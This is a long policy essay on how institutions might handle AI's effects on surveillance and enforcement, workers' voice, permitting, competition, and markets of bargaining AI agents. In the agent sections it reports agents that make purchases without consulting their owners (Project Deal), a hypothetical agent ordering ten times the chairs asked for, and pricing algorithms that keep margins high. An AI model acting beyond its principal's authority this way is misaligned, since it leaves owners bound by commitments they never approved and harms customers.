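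### Administrative effort as a check on power

Governments also need staff to enforce their rules, which has limited how far they can abuse their power. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 informers. Few governments could afford that many, roughly one for every 60 residents.

AI could make such monitoring cheap. Suppose a city has 10,000 cameras recording 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching it all would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If software could analyse an hour of video for ten cents, the job would cost $24,000 a day.

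In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the government the means to watch everyone or by making private groups so capable that the government could no longer enforce the law.

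Cheap monitoring could lead to what Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement", in which the authorities punish every minor offence. Their example is the rolling stop, which means slowing at a stop sign without halting. American drivers often do this at empty junctions, and the police usually ignore it. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the federal road safety agency had Tesla remove it from every car. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to enforce them selectively, so they would be much harsher if software applied them every time.

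But the effort that enforcement takes protects some people more than others. The American tax agency uses simple software to audit people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to check. Rich people's returns are complicated and need skilled staff to audit. Bullock and colleagues think better AI could reduce this unfairness, and that automated enforcement could push legislators to repeal outdated rules.

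Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows what can happen when a government automates the work of investigating people without replacing the check that this work provided. From 2016, software compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual tax records and assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system sent out about 20,000 letters a week. Many recipients had irregular work and owed nothing. In 2019, after a legal challenge, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The software was far simpler than modern AI, but it caused harm because it let the government accuse people with much less effort.

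A government could deliberately replace some of the lost effort. It could record the data and rule behind each automated decision and let an independent body inspect those records. It could also require an official to approve every penalty, or forbid the police to search camera footage for minor offences. Bullock and colleagues recommend human oversight, systems that outsiders can audit, and privacy technology that reveals only what an official needs to know. For example, an agency could learn that someone qualifies for a benefit without seeing all their bank records.

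Appeals could be especially useful if no penalty took effect until a person had heard the case. If the government sent 20,000 letters a week and 5% of recipients appealed, it would have to hold 1,000 hearings a week, which would give it good reason to make fewer mistakes. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, warns that appeals also require people who still have the expertise to challenge a decision. Sahoo's estimates of how quickly people would lose that expertise come from a simulation, not from data, but an official who spends years approving whatever the software recommends does risk losing it.

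The Australian government obeyed the court and refunded the money. Audit trails and appeals work only if governments obey the courts, and a government that no longer feared voters, strikes or its own officials could ignore a ruling against it.

### What to build, and who would enforce it

The other proposals have the same enforcement problem. Kulveit and colleagues would begin by measuring people's influence, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. They would limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They would strengthen people's influence through faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent their interests. They also want research into how a whole society of people and AI systems can keep serving human interests.

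They expect the limits to be stopgaps, because companies would try to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They admit "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. A court could enforce a ban on AI-owned assets today, but if a government later came to depend on tax revenue from AI-run businesses, enforcing the ban would reduce its income.

Drago and Laine state in The Intelligence Curse that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", and their programme relies heavily on technology. They want to spread AI widely, so that people can train models on their own knowledge and run them on affordable hardware. They oppose putting AI under one national or global authority, which could gain control of the whole economy and have no reason to give it up. Since a major attack or accident would strengthen the case for such an authority, they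 would first build defences, such as screening of DNA orders and more secure software. They would also make democratic institutions more responsive to citizens.

Widely held AI only partly passes the enforcement test. Leicht points out that if people owned valuable computing power but had no other leverage, a government could take it from them. Millions of home computers would be harder to seize than one data centre, but the most capable models run in data centres, and home users depend on a few chip makers.

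Drago and Laine also want to extend the period in which AI makes people more productive without replacing them, to give people time to acquire assets and organise. In April 2025, they estimated from METR's trend that it would be almost seven years before AI could reliably complete month-long software tasks. The task length METR measures was then doubling about every seven months. At the 2026 pace of one doubling every four months, the same progress would take about four years.

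Roger Myerson would strengthen local democracy, which he argues holds democracies together (*A Conversation with Roger Myerson*, Becker Friedman Institute, 2025). One reason, given in his paper *Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy* (2006), is that a mayor or governor who runs a place well can become a credible rival to national leaders, so voters have an alternative if those leaders govern badly. Local governments also employ many caretakers, whom AI may take longer to replace. But national leaders can remove local rivals if the constitution lets them. The British Parliament abolished the Greater London Council in 1986, when its Labour leaders were prominent opponents of the Conservative government. American states are safer because the federal constitution protects them, although someone still has to enforce it.

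Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool, along with changes to political institutions. If several companies could supply AI, none could bring a country to a halt by withdrawing its service. Competition would do less for workers, who would have no more leverage over five companies that do not need them than over one. Enforcement is also doubtful in Carvalho's scenario, in which the leading companies become partners of the state's security services. A government that relied on one for its defence would hesitate to break it up.

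Some kinds of leverage might grow. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own past statements. This could make voters harder to mislead, which would help as long as elections decided who governed, but it could not make a defeated government leave office.

Leicht would act before people lose their leverage, by building institutions for a world with less work and slowing automation where institutions cannot keep up. He concedes that nobody is close to a global, durable proposal that would let most people keep making valuable contributions. He also suggests keeping people in essential roles in the areas where AI improves most slowly. People in these roles have leverage only if the work would stop without them. For example, a safety driver in a car that can drive itself has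 a job only as long as the law requires one.

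## The case for protecting social standing and a say at work

A safety driver in a self-driving car still earns a wage, but nobody needs the driver's skill or asks how the car should behave. People who care most about social standing and a say at work want institutions to protect both directly. They usually start with Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian who tried to explain why Europe's market societies had collapsed into fascism and war.

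### Why labour is not an ordinary commodity

In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) defined a commodity as something people produce to sell. Cloth fits this definition, but labour does not, because it is "only another name for a human activity which goes with life itself". When demand for cloth falls, a merchant can store it until the price recovers, but an out-of-work weaver still has to eat, and may lose a home, a trade and the neighbours' respect before wages recover.

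Polanyi argued that social rules had governed work for most of history. Guilds and towns fixed what craftsmen earned and how many apprentices a master could take. In 1813 and 1814, Parliament repealed the Elizabethan law that regulated wages and apprenticeships in England. In 1834, it abolished the allowances that many parishes used to top up low pay, and employers could then buy labour like any other input.

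Those allowances matter to the debate about AI because they were an early income guarantee. In 1795, magistrates at Speenhamland, in Berkshire, drew up a scale that guaranteed a labourer 3 shillings a week when a gallon loaf cost 1 shilling, plus 1s 6d for each other family member. A family of four was due 7s 6d. If the labourer earned 5 shillings, the parish added 2s 6d. If the employer cut the wage to 4 shillings, the parish added 3s 6d, and the family's income stayed the same.

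Polanyi believed that parish allowances let employers cut pay at the parish's expense and destroyed labourers' self-respect. He thought the allowances might have raised wages if Parliament had not banned unions, since workers with a guaranteed income could have held out for more. Later historians doubt much of this account, which relies on a hostile official report. Mark Blaug argued in 1963 that parishes paid allowances because wages were already low. Still, if workers cannot bargain, employers could capture a wage top-up by cutting pay.

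As markets spread, people organised to limit them. Workers won factory laws and unions, landowners won tariffs on grain, and businesses came to rely on central banks to protect them from sudden falls in prices. Polanyi called the spread of markets and the resistance to it a "double movement".

The resistance could also turn authoritarian. In Polanyi's account, by the 1920s workers' parties had gained strength in parliaments while employers controlled industry, and each side could obstruct the other. Governments that tried to keep their currencies tied to gold also cut wages and social spending. Fascists offered a way out of the deadlock that required abolishing democracy.

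German election results support part of this argument. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning raised taxes and cut public spending by 8% after inflation. *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2020) compares more than a hundred cities and a thousand districts over four elections. Where austerity was one standard deviation deeper, the Nazi vote was two to five percentage points higher. The unemployed turned mainly to the communists. The Nazis gained from people slightly better off, who still had something to lose, which suggests that fear of losing one's position can matter as much as poverty. The study does not test Polanyi's claim about deadlock between workers and employers.

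Hodgson (2016) argues in *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society* that the line between "economic" and "social" behaviour, on which much of Polanyi's theory depends, is less clear than readers often assume.

### Shapiro's three principles

In 2026, Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, applied Polanyi's argument to AI in *The Next Great Transformation*, published in The Ideas Letter. He expects a backlash if people lose income and status to AI faster than institutions can adapt, and proposes three principles for avoiding it.

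Income support and wage insurance should expand automatically as displacement rises, without a new political decision each time. Protection should also preserve participation and status as well as income, which is why Shapiro rejects a basic income that comes without any role. And people should be able to see that society benefits from AI's gains. A public fund that owned shares in AI companies could pay for schools. Using the same money to reduce the national debt might help people as much, but it would do less to persuade them that the change was fair.

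Shapiro thinks none of the three main AI powers is well prepared. The United States leads in developing AI but does little to cushion its effects. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, but the country has no comparable programme for workers whom AI displaces. The European Union spent €3.3 trillion on social protection in 2023, about 19% of GDP, but has few leading AI companies whose profits could help fund that spending.

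China's government manages where AI replaces people. It has held back driverless taxis, partly to protect drivers' jobs, while promoting automation in factories and elder care, where workers are scarce. Shapiro considers this approach more sophisticated than repression but brittle, because it depends on control rather than consent.

Europe does not fit the theory well. Germany has a large welfare state and strong worker representation, yet the far-right AfD came second in the 2025 federal election with about a fifth of the vote. Shapiro's explanation is that Europe built its protections for an economy of large firms and steady jobs, and that they began to fail as work moved into services, well before AI.

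### What supporters would build

Supporters want workers to have a say before an employer introduces AI. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, would require employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult or even negotiate with staff over new systems. It would also put workers on company boards.

Early consultation can prevent simple mistakes. Friedler, Booth and colleagues (2026) report in *A people-first vision for the future of work* that utility workers at a union meeting in Cleveland described software that sent them on inefficient routes and down unsafe streets. The workers could have warned the designers about these problems. By contrast, the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE and computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University worked together to design an app that makes it easier for room attendants to report problems such as missing supplies.

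An agreement that covers only one firm can put it at a disadvantage. If one hospital promises to keep four nurses on a ward and its rival uses AI to manage with three, the rival has lower costs. Sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers' associations negotiate minimum terms for a whole industry, would hold both to the same standard. A law on minimum staffing, which Friedler and colleagues recommend for teaching and care, would do the same without a union.

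Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, would also create work. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he defines economic dignity as being able to support a family and spend time with it, pursue a purpose, and work without domination or humiliation. He would use revenue from AI to fund "double dignity jobs", in which decently paid workers help others live with dignity. There is plenty of such work to do. The United States has only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for the 8 to 16 million people with disabilities such as autism or Down's syndrome, and 8 million pupils attend schools without a counsellor.

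Jobs for the 14 million extra unemployed people in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would cost about $1.05 trillion a year at the $75,000 per job assumed in Sperling's example. That is roughly a third of his estimate for a basic income. The jobs would also have to improve, because about 40% of support workers leave within a year, often for better-paid routine work. Sperling does not expect every displaced programmer to become a carer.

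Sperling thinks voters would support this more readily than unconditional cash. In a survey he cites, Americans who imagined machines doing almost all paid work preferred, by two to one, that aid depend on some effort or contribution. Experiments that compare work with cash are a better guide to what helps people, since the survey only measures what they approve of. Sperling would also count serious unpaid care as a contribution, and in some cases pay for it.

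Shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more people. Sperling suggests that worker advocates consider a rule that would cut the standard American week to 32 hours after several years of exceptional productivity growth. An employer that needs 4,000 hours of work a week could then hire 125 people for 32 hours each instead of 100 people for 40. If the extra 25 people each needed family health insurance, which costs American employers about $20,000 a year, the employer would pay another $500,000 a year. The government would therefore have to subsidise the insurance or separate it from employment.

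### An AI rota in a hospital

German law gives workers a say through works councils, committees that represent them to management. Workers can elect one in any private workplace with at least five permanent employees. Suppose a privately owned hospital with a works council wants to use AI to write its nurses' rotas. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, advises companies to establish early whether they must involve the council.

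The hospital must first tell the works council about the plan and share the relevant documents, early enough for objections to affect it. The council can bring in an expert at the hospital's expense, because the law presumes the council needs one to assess AI. Since the software sets working hours and records what nurses do, the hospital also needs the council's agreement. The two sides might agree that nurses see their rotas four weeks ahead, that a ward manager can overrule the software, and that nobody uses its data to discipline staff. If negotiations fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

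The agreement could begin with a three-month trial on two wards. Suppose late changes to the rota fall from 100 a month to 60, but the number affecting part-time nurses, who make up a third of the staff, rises from 33 to 40. At the review, the council could insist on a limit on late changes for each nurse before the hospital extends the software to other wards.

If the software later rates a nurse as unreliable and the hospital wants to dismiss her, managers must first explain their reasons to the works council, or the dismissal is void. The council can object, and the nurse can take the case to a labour court.

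People who work through apps have often lacked such protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to end a worker's contract or close their account. Spain's Riders Law of 2021 requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), such laws involve representatives because a single worker rarely has the expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system.

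American nurses have to win similar rights one contract at a time. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The health-care company Kaiser Permanente has agreed with an alliance of unions to include workers in decisions about AI, as MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports.

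### What worker representation has achieved

Giving workers seats on company boards seems to change little. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reviews research on codetermination, the legal right of workers to take part in running a firm. Germany used to require its stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the board that supervises management. In 1994, it dropped this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones, which let economists compare firms founded just before and just after the change.

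Wages were almost the same in both groups, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Workers' share of revenue did not rise either. But firms with worker representatives did not cut investment, although critics had predicted they would. A 1991 Finnish reform raised wages slightly and productivity by more. One likely reason for the weak effects is that shareholders can nearly always outvote workers. Board seats of this kind would therefore do little to redirect the 81% rise in capital income in the extreme scenario.

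Works councils have more power over daily decisions, and the evidence for them is stronger. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It matches production workers in those plants with similar workers elsewhere, then compares the results in plants with and without a works council. The councils made workers about four percentage points more likely to stay with the plant. They also raised wages by about 3.5% for older workers and those doing routine manual tasks, mainly by preventing pay cuts.

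The councils did not stop firms from buying robots. Plants with a council bought better robots than other plants did, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. The share of workers in training was normally about five percentage points higher at plants with a council, and the gap rose to about 15 points while the robots arrived. Better managers at these plants may explain the differences, which matching similar plants cannot fully rule out.

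The effect on job security appeared only where firms could easily find replacements, since firms that struggled to hire kept their workers anyway. If AI makes people easier to replace, a legal right to object might still protect them, as long as courts enforce it. However, factory robots are only a rough guide to the effects of AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption* describes the effect of worker voice on new technology as "largely unstudied", and its researchers are now examining how German works councils influence firms' use of AI.

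Workers have won protections on AI through union contracts, though the contracts don't yet show how many jobs these protections save. The screenwriters' 2023 contract forbids studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. Actors won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. The journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA has roughly 85 to 90 contracts with terms on AI, according to Allwork.Space's *Union contracts emerge as one of workers' strongest AI protections* (2026).

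Staff at the news company Politico have already enforced contract terms on AI. An arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that Politico had broken its contract by launching AI tools without the notice and human oversight it had promised. The tools were already in use by then, so even a good clause may not stop an employer in time.

### People without a large employer or a steady job

Most workers have no such contract. Nearly 90% of the American workforce, about 130 million people, has no union representation, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Findeisen and colleagues note that even in Germany, works councils cover 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees but only 9% in those with 5 to 50. Freelancers usually have no representatives to elect, and they can lose all their work without anyone dismissing them.

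Representation can also favour people who already have jobs. In the robot study, older workers gained most from works councils, while younger workers who left their plants generally found new jobs. AI may instead harm younger workers more, since the clearest sign of displacement so far is among them. A works council could protect every current employee by agreeing that the firm will stop hiring beginners, who have no vote in council elections.

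Some proposals would extend representation to people outside large firms. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) gives the example of Denmark's Hilfr2 agreement, which covers cleaners who find work through an online platform. IPPR proposes a levy to fund a digital wallet that each worker could spend on union membership, training or legal help, and keep when changing jobs. A freelance translator could use it to join an association that negotiated standard contracts. But if a client replaced the translator with AI, the association would have no right to be consulted.

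Shapiro accepts that stronger unions and labour laws will not be enough. If labour's share of the economy's income falls, collective bargaining reaches less of that income. He would therefore protect income rather than particular jobs, and place more of the obligations on AI companies and platforms. Because these companies can move their profits abroad, countries could require them to pay taxes and meet social obligations in return for market access.

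Shapiro would also give status to people outside ordinary employment, by paying for family care and supporting cooperatives and civic organisations. It is harder to give these people the say that employees have. A hospital nurse can vote for a works council, but a woman who looks after her father at home cannot, even if her city uses AI to decide how many hours of help he gets. Shapiro would strengthen local institutions but does not specify what power they would have over such a decision.

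## The case for making it easier to build, compete and trade

The woman who looks after her father might care less about how the city shares out home care if there were more of it. People who want institutions to make it easier to build, compete and trade think most plans for AI concentrate on dividing or defending what the economy already produces. They think the largest loss could be the gains that permits, licences, dominant firms or unclear laws prevent.

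These losses are easy to overlook. An accountant who loses a job can complain to a member of Congress, but nobody knows who would have lived in a block of flats that never got permission. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, estimates that AI could raise annual productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points for a decade. National income would then be about 7% higher after ten years. If obstacles delayed the gains by five years, the increase would be only about 3.5%, and the income missed over the decade would total more than a quarter of one year's national income.

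People who care most about transfers or wages also have reason to support making it easier to build, compete and trade. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the economy grows enough to make large transfers affordable, and whether the average wage rises or falls depends on how easily firms can add capital.

### Permits, licences and the cost of living

An AI company can release a new model within months but may wait years for the electricity to run it. Anthropic says that state reviews can make a new American power line take ten years or more to build, and that a new power station typically waits four to six years for approval to connect to the grid. Anthropic has an interest in faster approvals because it needs data centres, but the same delays hold up wind farms and electricity for homes. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of projects waiting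 for a connection at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of all existing American power stations, though developers will abandon many of those projects.

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it, and opponents can sue if they think the study missed something. In December 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit such lawsuits and speed up reviews that take five or more years (Associated Press, *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*). The Senate passed its own bill on 19 November 2026 (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). The Senate bill would also make data centres pay for the extra electricity they use (Daly, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*, 2026).

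Faster approval usually takes away somebody's chance to object. Indigenous groups say the Senate bill would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reports that clean-energy advocates thought the reforms crucial for moving away from fossil fuels, while some other environmentalists were sceptical. These concerns could complicate the bill's passage in the House, according to *Bipartisan permitting bill sparks fight over costs, environmental protections* (Reed, 2026).

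Occupational licences similarly restrict the supply of workers. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in an occupation by 17 to 27%. Licences can also determine what AI may do. If only a lawyer may give legal advice, a company cannot sell an AI system's advice to a tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer. Some licences protect customers who cannot judge the quality of the work, such as homeowners who cannot tell whether their wiring could start a fire. The case for reform is strongest where a rule keeps people out of an occupation without making anyone safer, as when a state makes an experienced nurse from elsewhere repeat her training.

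Cheap AI services would do little for living costs if housing, energy and care stayed scarce. Suppose a household spends $20,000 a year on rent and $5,000 on services such as tutoring, tax advice and routine legal work. If AI cuts the price of those services by 80%, the household saves $4,000. But its neighbours save money too, and if the city has no more homes than before, they all have more to spend on the same homes, and a 20% rise in rent would take the whole $4,000.

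More building can prevent this. In 2016, Auckland allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, and construction boomed. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy, an economist at the University of Auckland, estimated that six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26 to 33% lower than they would have been without the change. Other economists dispute the size of the effect, because the estimate depends on which cities Auckland is compared with.

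Care is harder to make cheaper because most of its cost is people's time. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations rise by a third, which benefits carers but makes care more expensive. Making it easier to enter care work would lower the price of care, partly by reducing carers' wage gains.

### Competition

AI makes goods cheaper only if firms have to pass on their savings. Suppose AI cuts the cost of drafting a contract from $500 to $20. If ten firms offer the service, each can win customers by charging less than the others, and the price falls towards $20. A single supplier might charge $400 and keep most of the gain.

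Aghion fears a repeat of what happened after the boom in information technology in the 1990s. Productivity grew quickly at first, but then companies such as Google, Amazon and Walmart became dominant, fewer new American firms appeared, and productivity growth slowed. Average mark-ups, the gap between prices and costs, rose mainly because firms with high mark-ups gained market share. Other economists think growth slowed because the easy gains from computers had run out, which competition policy could not have fixed.

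Suppose three doctors start a company whose AI reads heart scans. They need scans to train it, computing power to run it and probably a general AI model to build on. A large technology company might sell them all of these while offering hospitals a competing scan reader. To change this, the French AI commission that Aghion co-chaired in 2024 recommended wider access to training data, support for open-source models, and investment in computing power that researchers and small firms could share.

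It would also extend the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest online platforms can use their position, to cover everything from cloud computing to AI models. The act already bans those platforms from ranking their own products above a rival's. A similar rule for AI could stop the technology company from giving its own scan reader better terms than the doctors get. But Aghion warns that too much regulation hurts start-ups more than large firms, which can afford the lawyers.

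These measures would probably do more for firms that use AI than for firms that want to build the most capable models. Shared public computers could let the doctors adapt an existing model, but few governments could fund a rival to the leading developers.

AI agents might also make large firms larger. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that firms stop growing partly because managers struggle to coordinate more people and pass on what they know. Agents can share information almost instantly, and what one copy learns can improve all the others. In one model the paper describes, as coordination becomes easier, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. Customers could still benefit if those firms competed with one another.

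Even separate firms may stop competing if software sets their prices. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Researchers found that profit margins rose at stations with local rivals. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Competition law mainly forbids firms to agree on prices, so it is poorly suited to cases where two algorithms learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

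Shoppers may also need a right to choose their agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A shop's own agent has better information about the stock but may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. If the shop blocks outside agents, customers cannot easily compare its prices with a rival's. Forcing shops to admit every agent would raise their costs, because agents can send far more requests than human visitors and shops pay for the traffic. The internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI systems that visit them.

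### How agents could make more deals possible

Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because arranging them would cost more than they are worth. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately. Obadia (2026) writes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements. This is partly because an agent's time is cheap. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hold many negotiations at once and start them much earlier, for example by looking in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

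In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, imagines a family whose child has asthma. The family's AI agent charges diesel lorries a fee to use the street, and each lorry's agent decides whether to pay it or take another route. He thinks such bargains could replace many blunt rules, because a ban stops urgent deliveries as well as pointless trips.

A hypothetical data centre shows how much the cost of bargaining could matter. It would be worth $5 million to its developer and harm 2,000 nearby households by $500 each, or $1 million in total. The developer could compensate everyone and still be $4 million ahead. But if lawyers and meetings cost $3,000 per household, bargaining would cost $6 million, which is more than the deal would gain. If AI agents could do the work for $20 per household, it would cost $40,000, leaving $3.96 million for the two sides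 to share.

Who gets that money depends on who has the right to refuse. If the residents have that right and reach a deal, the table assumes that the two sides split the remaining gain equally.

| Legal right | Bargaining cost per household | Is it built? | Developer | Each household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents can refuse | $3,000 | No | $0 | $0 |
| Residents can refuse | $20 | Yes | Gains $1.98 million | Receives $1,490, so gains $990 after the harm |
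| Developer can build without consent | Either | Yes | Gains $5 million | Loses $500 |

If the developer can build without consent, easy bargaining does not help the residents. They would pay at most $1 million to stop a project worth $5 million to the developer. If the harm were instead $3,000 per household, or $6 million in total, the data centre would do more harm than good. But to stop it, each household would still have to pay the developer at least $2,500, which a household without savings could not do. Krier accepts that wealth affects such outcomes and calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

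If residents instead have the right to refuse, and all 2,000 households must agree, the last one can demand a huge payment. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each household privately enters the lowest payment it would accept and software makes the developer a single offer. Since everyone gets the same payment, a household rarely gains by exaggerating and might lose the deal. But if the family with an asthmatic child really needed $10,000, paying every household that much would cost $20 million. The club would have to either pay that family more, which would reward exaggeration, or let the majority overrule it.

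No software can fully solve this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. AI agents make negotiating easier, but their owners still gain by bluffing. In simulated negotiations, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agreement almost disappeared in one set-up when the seller's agent knew moderately more than the buyer's. That result rests on only a few runs, but it shows that bargaining can fail even when it is easy to do.

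### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

People will trade with a stranger's agent only if someone has to honour its promises. Courts can already handle simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot, as it was for the rest of its website.

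Harder cases arise when an AI agent has more freedom. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to furnish a new branch, and it orders 400 chairs instead of 40. The owner never approved that number, the developer could not have foreseen it, and the furniture maker has already bought the wood. The law usually binds people to what their human representatives do within the authority they appear to have. Applying that rule to AI agents might protect the furniture maker, but it would leave the café owner with the bill even if the software was at fault.

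In one approach that Hadfield and Koh describe, a government could require every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for it. But courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harm they could not foresee or prevent, so lawmakers would probably have to write new rules.

Alternatively, the law could treat an AI agent as a legal person, like a company, with its own assets that a court could seize. As with limited liability, the firm that profited from the agent might owe nothing beyond those assets. If an agent with $10,000 caused $1 million of harm, its victims would then bear the other $990,000. Compulsory insurance could cover part of that loss.

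Prevention may be easier than recovering the money later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that ties every agent to an identified legal person and checks each action before it takes effect. If the café owner had set a $5,000 limit, that check would have stopped the order.

When several agents cause harm together, it is even harder to hold one of them responsible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a corporation. But unlike a corporation, a loose group of agents might not have a bank account from which to pay damages.

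Markets full of agents would also need rules for emergencies. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes, although most of the value soon returned. Tomašev and colleagues propose that software monitor agents' trades and freeze suspicious ones, with people handling the most difficult cases. They recommend trying this first in small, supervised markets, such as one for managing a university campus's electricity. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might also license agents for risky work such as finance, but this would bring back the problem of licences that keep newcomers out.

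### When faster markets favour better agents

Easier bargaining could still leave people worse off if the other side has a better agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. Without consulting anyone, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had.

Anthropic also gave some people a weaker model in other versions of the market. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. People did not notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve its results, so people could not make up for a weak agent this way. This was one office with little at stake, but *The Automated but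 Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of weaker agents lost money to stronger ones in simulated consumer deals.

In the data-centre example, suppose the residents' agents were so weak that each household accepted $510 instead of $1,490. The deal would still go ahead and every household would still benefit, but $1.96 million of the gains would go to the developer instead of the households. Total gains would be the same, so measuring only the total would miss this change.

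Krier expects good agents to become cheap and billionaires to use the same ones as everyone else, as they do with phones. Krier would also have governments provide a basic agent to people who cannot afford one. That may work for everyday purchases, but when more is at stake, the richer side can pay for more computing power if that improves its agent's performance. A developer with $5 million at stake could sensibly spend $100,000 on a negotiation. A single household could not, but 2,000 households could match the developer by paying $50 each into a bargaining club, so the right to organise matters as much as the quality of each agent. Tomašev and colleagues would give every user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources, but accept that more capable agents might still use their budgets better.

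Some friction in trading is useful. A tailored job application used to take an evening to write, which showed that the applicant was interested. Shahidi and colleagues warn that now that AI can write hundreds, employers may receive so many that choosing the right person becomes harder. They expect platforms to bring back some friction, for example by charging for each post.

### What voters decided about data centres

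On 3 November 2026, American voters with the right to refuse data centres favoured limiting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, as Bonatesta reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews. These places are not a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute.

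Local votes on data centres partly support the case for better bargaining. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, found that people were worried about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also reports anger about pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Residents bear these burdens, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. A tenant in Texas might pay slightly more for AI because of bans in Ohio but has no vote there. If developers had to pay for grid upgrades and compensate the neighbours, more towns might approve data centres.

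But few of the measures required compensation. Of the 27 that voters approved to limit or oppose data centres, 17 were full or partial bans. Only one, in Perry, Ohio, was about money. It requires developers seeking certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Two others, in Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, let large projects go ahead if voters approve them, which leaves room for a deal.

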